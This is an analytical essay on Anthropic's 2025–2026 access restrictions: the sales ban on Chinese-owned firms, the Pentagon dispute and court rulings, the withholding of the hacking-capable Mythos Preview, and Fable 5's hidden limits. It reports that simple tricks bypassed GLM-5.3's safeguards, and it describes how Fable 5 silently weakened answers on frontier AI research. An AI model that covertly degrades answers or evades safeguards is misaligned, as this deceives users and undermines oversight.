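Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, sells access to them and keeps the weights private. Two disputes over its terms concerned who could use the models and for what, so the delay calculation does not apply. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. A few months later it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors.

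### The ownership rule

Anthropic already refused to sell to companies based in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, but some Chinese companies got access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, bars any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a place where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. That includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with headquarters in such a place. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore lost access. Anthropic gave majority ownership as one example of control, so a smaller stake might also count.

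Anthropic's main reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It also worried about distillation, or training one model on the answers of another, and about Chinese companies using Claude to compete with American ones. The last concern is as much about business as safety. But Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports an executive's estimate to the Financial Times that the rule would reduce Anthropic's revenue by low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic adopted the rule by choice, unlike the export control order that the US government issued over its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

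The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies that the rule could affect. All three build their own models, so they needed Claude less than most customers did. They had more to lose from the ban on distillation, but that ban is hard to enforce. Copying the skills of a strong model would take more text than Stanford's researchers needed for Alpaca, but a company could still collect a lot of it through one intermediary that Anthropic missed.

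A restriction like this can also send customers to the rivals it is meant to hold back. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) linked the growth of homegrown Chinese models to earlier American limits, since ChatGPT and similar products were already unavailable in China. The link is plausible because a protected home market gives developers customers and money for research. But Chinese companies had other reasons to build models, and the 2025 rule came too late to explain the quality those models had already reached. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pressed for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled Silicon Valley with an advanced model. Chinese progress up to September 2025 was therefore probably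 more a cause of Anthropic's restriction than a result of it.

### Claude's terms for military users

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic was defending old limits and had not tightened any. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov. The usage policy for Claude Gov was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

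These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to prevent a forbidden use. The department did not treat the limits as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

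In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered staff to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

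Amodei explained Anthropic's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He argued that AI enabled surveillance that existing law had not been written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

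The two sides seemed to agree about the uses themselves. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quotes the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic could have accepted the clause, or the department the limits, without giving up much.

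But Amodei also worried about surveillance that the law permits. For example, an agency might lawfully hold thousands of scattered records about a person, and a model could combine them into a profile that no analyst would have time to compile. A clause allowing all lawful uses would permit that, and the government's lawyers would decide what was lawful. The disagreement was mainly about who should set the limits.

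### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that other vendors had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

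Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments like Hegseth's. He wrote on Truth Social that the company was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to make the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

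The same day, the General Services Administration suspended Claude on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. State Department staff were told in an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, the Department of Energy's nuclear security agency and Homeland Security followed within days.

The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March, and Fortune (2026) called the designation unprecedented. The designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), the chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so most customers were unaffected. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael was still emailing Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

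### The case for each side

The department's basic argument was that elected officials and their appointees should decide how to fight wars, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, made a similar argument in court and after the August ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential software keeps control over lawful military uses.

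As an example of that uncertainty, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it is the department's best practical argument, since an officer in the middle of an operation might not have time to call a company. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that identify the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had confirmed to the department that the company did not object to that use.

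Anthropic did not dispute that the military makes its own decisions, but argued that it knew its model's weaknesses better than its customers did, and that a company should be free to say what its product cannot safely do. It also submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or switch off a copy of Claude running on the department's systems.

The government's account of the danger then changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk of harmful changes in a future version. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, although testing cannot rule out every hidden behaviour. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model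 whose inner workings are opaque, but said Anthropic differed from other developers because the government did not trust it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) could review his use of one of them. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
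|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, originally passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and the orders to agencies | 8 April: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the department, by two votes to one |
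| Position in early December 2026 | Court has set the designation aside | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out. To win such a claim, a company has to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same anyway. Lin relied on Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and on the fact that the government acted a day after Amodei's statement. In a memo justifying the designation, Michael had also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought a department that truly feared sabotage would not have threatened to declare Anthropic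 essential or kept negotiating with it.

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained AI during an active war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

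In September, Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in ruling that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions", but held that the company's conduct is what matters. Anthropic has no off switch, but it trains every new version, and the department can't keep using an old one forever. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse functions that the department considered necessary. The majority also had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

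Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" in the 2018 law means deliberate, deceptive subversion because it appears beside words such as "sabotage", and that a contractor openly enforcing restrictions on its product is not doing this. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

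On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling stops the agencies it covers from carrying out Trump's order, but they can still choose another supplier for lawful reasons.

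### Did the limits cause the retaliation?

The judges also disagreed about why the department excluded Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's majority held that it did so because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. In an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the panel had taken much the same view, calling the refusal the impetus for Hegseth's decision. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to the punishment.

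Each is probably partly right. The limits had been in force for about two years without trouble, so they did not provoke the conflict by themselves. It started when the department changed its policy and Anthropic would not follow. Lin also read a government filing as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had signed. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum, which offered to spare the company if it signed. The refusal therefore seems to be why the department broke with Anthropic.

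It does not explain why the response was so severe. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch. The department had no contractual need to stop its contractors from using Claude in unrelated work, and the housing regulator and the Treasury did not need to drop it either. Those measures, and the language Trump and Hegseth used to announce them, fit Lin's conclusion that the government wanted to make an example of a company that had argued with it in public. The response looks like reactance by officials who could use state power.

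### Support for Anthropic

The dispute also produced a reaction against the government. By 22 April, outside groups had filed fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic's main argument in the D.C. Circuit, and the next day Thayer filed the only one supporting the department. Anthropic's supporters included former defence secretary Leon Panetta, former secretaries of the armed services and former national security officials. Civil liberties groups, investors, Catholic theologians and several technology trade associations also supported the company. According to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that wrote a brief for 149 former judges, the judges argued that the ordinary rules of judicial review have no national security exception.

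Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief in their personal capacities. In California, 38 people working at major AI companies told Lin that the punishment would discourage open debate about the risks of AI among those who understand it best. They had no commercial reason to help a rival, so their support is more telling than that of the trade associations, whose members feared similar treatment. But briefs come from organised and motivated people, and many of these briefs defended free speech or fair procurement. People can object to the punishment and still think the department should decide how to use the software it buys.

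### What the retaliation changed

Anthropic kept both limits. On the day of Hegseth's post, it said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, and it was still fighting the designation in court nine months later. Negotiation had achieved more than threats did, since the company gave up most of its other restrictions before anyone threatened it. It considered the two remaining limits essential to its purpose, so it may have had little more that it was willing to concede under pressure.

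Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the designation meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These are a litigant's estimates, and Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures within a month. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen in the meantime.

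Parts of the government also still wanted Anthropic's models. In April, White House officials and Amodei were discussing how to work together on Claude Mythos, a new model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. This weakened the punishment, and Lin cited it as evidence that the security fears were not sincere.

*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the punishment. An agreement announced that quickly was almost certainly under discussion beforehand, which suggests that OpenAI was not giving way out of fear. Hegseth had also said that other vendors never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI's deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. The retaliation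 may therefore have rewarded OpenAI's existing position without changing it.

The deal also limits what Anthropic's refusal can achieve for safety, because keeping Claude out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons cannot stop the department from pursuing either.

The more lasting effect may be on the law. Before this case, a company could reasonably assume that refusing a contract term would at worst lose it the contract. The D.C. Circuit has now held that the government may treat a supplier's control over its own model as a national security risk, even if the supplier is honest about its restrictions and means well. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warned of the uncertainty it creates for contractors. Henderson expected the decision to affect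 Anthropic's replacement first, because that company will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

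## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld for its hacking ability, April 2026

In April 2026, while Anthropic was suing the Pentagon, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that other parts of the government were eager to use. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and decided not to sell it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Critics questioned the danger, Anthropic's motive and its choice of partners, and a Chinese company promoted an open model as the alternative. Anthropic already keeps its models' weights private, so the restriction affected only access to the model as a hosted service.

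### What Anthropic announced

To attack a program, someone needs both a vulnerability and an exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its developers did not intend. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw, for example to crash the program or run the attacker's own commands. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

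One flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had gone unnoticed for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. For flaws still unrepaired, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that hides the details but lets anyone check later that Anthropic already had them.

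Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning, so withholding it because of its hacking ability also denied customers its other uses. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page document about the model's capabilities, its first such document for a model it was not selling.

Project Glasswing began with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

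Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to the general public. It wanted to sell models of the same class eventually, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a weaker model, but didn't set a date or say how well they had to work. In May it still thought safeguards lagged behind the models, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the general public.

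### Was the model as dangerous as Anthropic said?

Outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims in April. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who did not doubt some of the results but wanted to know how much people had helped the model. The sceptic suspected Anthropic of planting "seeds in the hype garden".

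The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was able to test the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done even once.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence two months after the announcement. The research institute combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit-building, into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had found the two models level, but they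 used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In April, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level, and in May they were 262 percent above it. But Anthropic was also paying for extensive searching at the time, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

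AISLE, a security start-up, made the most direct challenge, saying that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised. If so, withholding Mythos Preview kept less from attackers than it seemed to, because anyone could already download a model with part of the same ability.

However, recognising a known flaw, as in AISLE's test, is easier than discovering one, because the tester already knows which program to look at. A real search covers huge amounts of code, nearly all of it harmless, and a model that flagged all code as flawed would catch every known flaw and still be useless. A fair comparison would run the models over the same complete programs on the same budget and count the false alarms. AISLE's result is also little evidence of how well the models build exploits, which is where Mythos Preview was furthest ahead. In June AISLE claimed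 that its own system outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). That claim was about AISLE's whole product rather than a small model alone.

Two open-source projects had very different experiences. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than the AI tools the project had used before. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, had already fixed the bugs he found with early access to a similar OpenAI program. In the autumn, Anthropic's scanner sent him 372 more reports, and he could find no false alarms among them. His account, *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), gives some of the credit to the software Anthropic built around the model, which runs the program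 and confirms each crash. Neither case isolates the model's own contribution.

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thought Mythos Preview improved on them there mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which saves experts' time. So AISLE's objection somewhat weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could find these flaws, but it is a much weaker argument against restricting a model that could also turn them into working attacks.

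### Computing power and fairness

Anthropic might also have had a commercial reason to limit access. If it was short of computing power, it could not have served a model that was expensive to run to everyone, and citing safety would have looked better than admitting the shortage. The high price it set for partners is consistent with this, although a price need not reflect what a model costs to run.

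Anthropic's later conduct fits the safety explanation better than a shortage of computing power. When it released Fable 5 in June, it also released Mythos 5, which Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards removed. The two models should need about the same computing power, so a shortage can't explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public but Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations. A shortage could still help explain why Anthropic sold no model of this class to the public in the two months before Fable 5.

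Z.ai, a Beijing company that publishes open models, made the most prominent complaint about fairness. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers also needed advanced tools for cyber defence, and that a few closed providers should not control those tools. Z.ai had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable, because Glasswing's best-known partners could already afford good security staff, while volunteers maintain much of the most widely used free software.

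The case for starting with large companies is that their software runs almost everywhere, so repairing it protects people who never use the model. Anthropic also let open-source maintainers apply for access from the start, and its April announcement mentioned a future verification program for security professionals. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that Anthropic expanded Glasswing beyond its first 50 or so partners in June. In October, Anthropic let open-source projects request free scans and divided access for professionals into three tiers. Because it had announced part of this before the criticism, the wider access is only weak evidence that the complaints worked.

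### Rivals that challenged the restriction and copied it

Chinese companies soon claimed or promised equivalents. In June the security firm 360 said its vulnerability-finding system had reached Mythos's level, though nobody outside the company had verified this. The same month, Z.ai's chief executive told Elon Musk that the company's GLM models would be in Mythos's class before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026).

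Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and presented it as a challenge to restricted access. It also promised an "Open Source Shield" program to audit open-source projects and give their developers access to the model. These are the results that Z.ai reported:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, known vulnerabilities | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
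| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

The tie in the first row means little. According to Epoch AI, CyberGym tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of an old vulnerability in it, and the best models were already close to the highest possible score. Mythos 5 was well ahead in the other rows, which are better for telling strong models apart.

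It is unclear how much GLM-5.3 was a reaction to Anthropic's restriction. Z.ai regularly published open models, and it built GLM-5.3 by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2, which it had released in June, so it did not start a new project in protest. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cybersecurity tasks. Mythos's fame probably made cybersecurity skills more attractive to develop, much as the publicity around GPT-3 had encouraged other companies to build large language models. Anthropic would have attracted much of that attention even if it had sold Mythos Preview to everyone.

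Z.ai also adopted part of the approach it criticised. It held back the weights for about two weeks of safety checks, gave selected partners early access, and reserved the most sensitive functions of its own service for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. He described the plan as a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics". But Z.ai then published the weights for everyone. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies the licence as MIT, one of the most permissive in software.

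OpenAI also ran restricted programs. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program loosened safeguards for approved defenders, and in June it announced Project Daybreak, an effort with partners to find and repair flaws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with strong hacking skills three days after Z.ai's announcement. OpenAI was the company best placed to undercut Anthropic by offering everyone an unrestricted model, but it chose to vet its users as well. Competition did affect the terms of access. Axios reported in June that OpenAI had made its specialised cyber model more permissive.

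The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also responded in June, urging organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users.

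### How long the head start lasted

Uren declared the debate over too early. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the best open model of that month was similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February model, which was much weaker than Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic on 29 September, reported that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests, and none of them worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic was judging a competitor and had reason to stress the danger of open weights, but the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3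 the strongest open model it had tested, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, which still left it behind the leading closed models.

No open model had matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index by late October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*.

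| Model | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to partners | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | by October | 171 |

The best closed models gained 14 points between March and October, so GLM-5.3's five-point shortfall amounts to two or three months of progress. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores depend on only a few tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the same index to compare the best open model with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so with that gap an open model would be expected to match it between early October and early November. None had done so by 23 October, 199 days after the announcement.

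The length of the head start therefore depends on what counts as a substitute.

| Substitute for Mythos Preview | Available | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| A slightly weaker served model, GPT-5.5 | April | less than a month |
| A served model of the same class with safeguards, Fable 5 | 9 June | 63 days |
| An open model of nearly equal ability, GLM-5.3 | about the end of August | nearly five months |
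| An open model with an equal score on Epoch AI's index | not by 23 October | more than six months |

Only the 63 days can count as delay caused by the restriction. If Anthropic would otherwise have sold Mythos Preview on 7 April, as it sold its other models, the public waited two months for served access. Competition from GPT-5.5 may have shortened the wait, but there is no sign that protest did. Ordinary customers got Fable 5 only with its safeguards, so those who wanted the full hacking ability waited longer. For open weights, r and n are the same date, because Anthropic would not have published the weights anyway. Attackers lacked a downloadable equivalent for five or six months, but most of that wait came from the difficulty of building one.

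The head start also began before the announcement, since many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than past trends suggested. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the closed trend, as Epoch AI estimated, an open model would have been expected to match it 11 to 14 months after its release, between March and June 2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to matching it in under five months. Competition to match Mythos may have sped up Z.ai's work, which would be a reactance effect. But GPT-5.5 was almost as good as Mythos Preview within weeks, so Mythos Preview may have been less exceptional than the seven-month estimate implies. If its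 lead was only three months, the low end of Epoch AI's confidence interval, the expected wait would be seven to ten months.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Commey's test for a successful restriction was whether defenders turned their access into working protection before attackers found a substitute. Several large partners did so quickly. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and similar models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

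Open-source software was slower to benefit. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. By its May report, it had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. That number was low partly because maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

That excuse had weakened by November, when Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the record. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his figures, which go up to 2 November.

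| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the 5,083 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Only 15 of those fixes had come since early September, during which time Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total. By then it had given 150 more organisations access.

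Garrity's figures understate what the program achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger includes only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, so it omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. It also misses some open-source fixes because maintainers don't announce every patch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Garrity took this as a sign that the findings mattered little, but timely repairs by defenders could also explain it.

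He was right about the bottleneck, however, because finding flaws had become easy while checking and repairing them still took skilled people. In early October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities, of which it had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. It began sending unchecked reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them, which shifted the checking to the people with the least time to do it. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 of the 45 reports he received and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The 372 reports sent to Radare2 were much better, but its maintainer runs the project alone as a hobby and has a policy of fixing any known vulnerability within a day.

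AI cannot yet do the repairs reliably either. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on patching six difficult vulnerabilities, varying the instructions and how much the models could test their work. The models seldom closed every route of attack without breaking something else. They often repaired only some of the faulty code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but did not fix the cause.

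Even a correct fix can help attackers at first, because the published code shows them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, defenders needed to deliver fixes quickly as well as write them, and thousands of the flaws Anthropic had found still had no fix.

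The consequences were only beginning to show by autumn. In October, a run of critical flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, strained security teams. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier views about open models that month. He thought the strain looked like "the system working" and expected the wave of newly discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

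## Claude Fable 5: hidden limits on AI research, then a government order, June 2026

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class it sold to the public. That day, AI researchers noticed that Anthropic had set the model to give weaker answers about building advanced AI without telling users. The company agreed to make that limit visible within about a day. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone until 1 July. Some commentators predicted that developers would now switch from closed American models to open ones, and usage figures for June provide a first test of that prediction.

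### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. If a classifier detected a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or one aimed at copying Claude's skills by distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 replied instead and the user saw a notice. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95 percent of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8.

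Anthropic treated a fourth subject, the development of frontier language models, differently. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and the user would see no notice. Anthropic disclosed this in one passage of the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, and later replaced the passage. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert quoted it in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. It gave three examples of how Anthropic might weaken an answer:

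- changing the user's prompt before the model received it
- using steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction
- retraining a small part of the model for the purpose

The limit was meant for work such as building systems that train large models across many chips, or designing those chips. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations, according to wording thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

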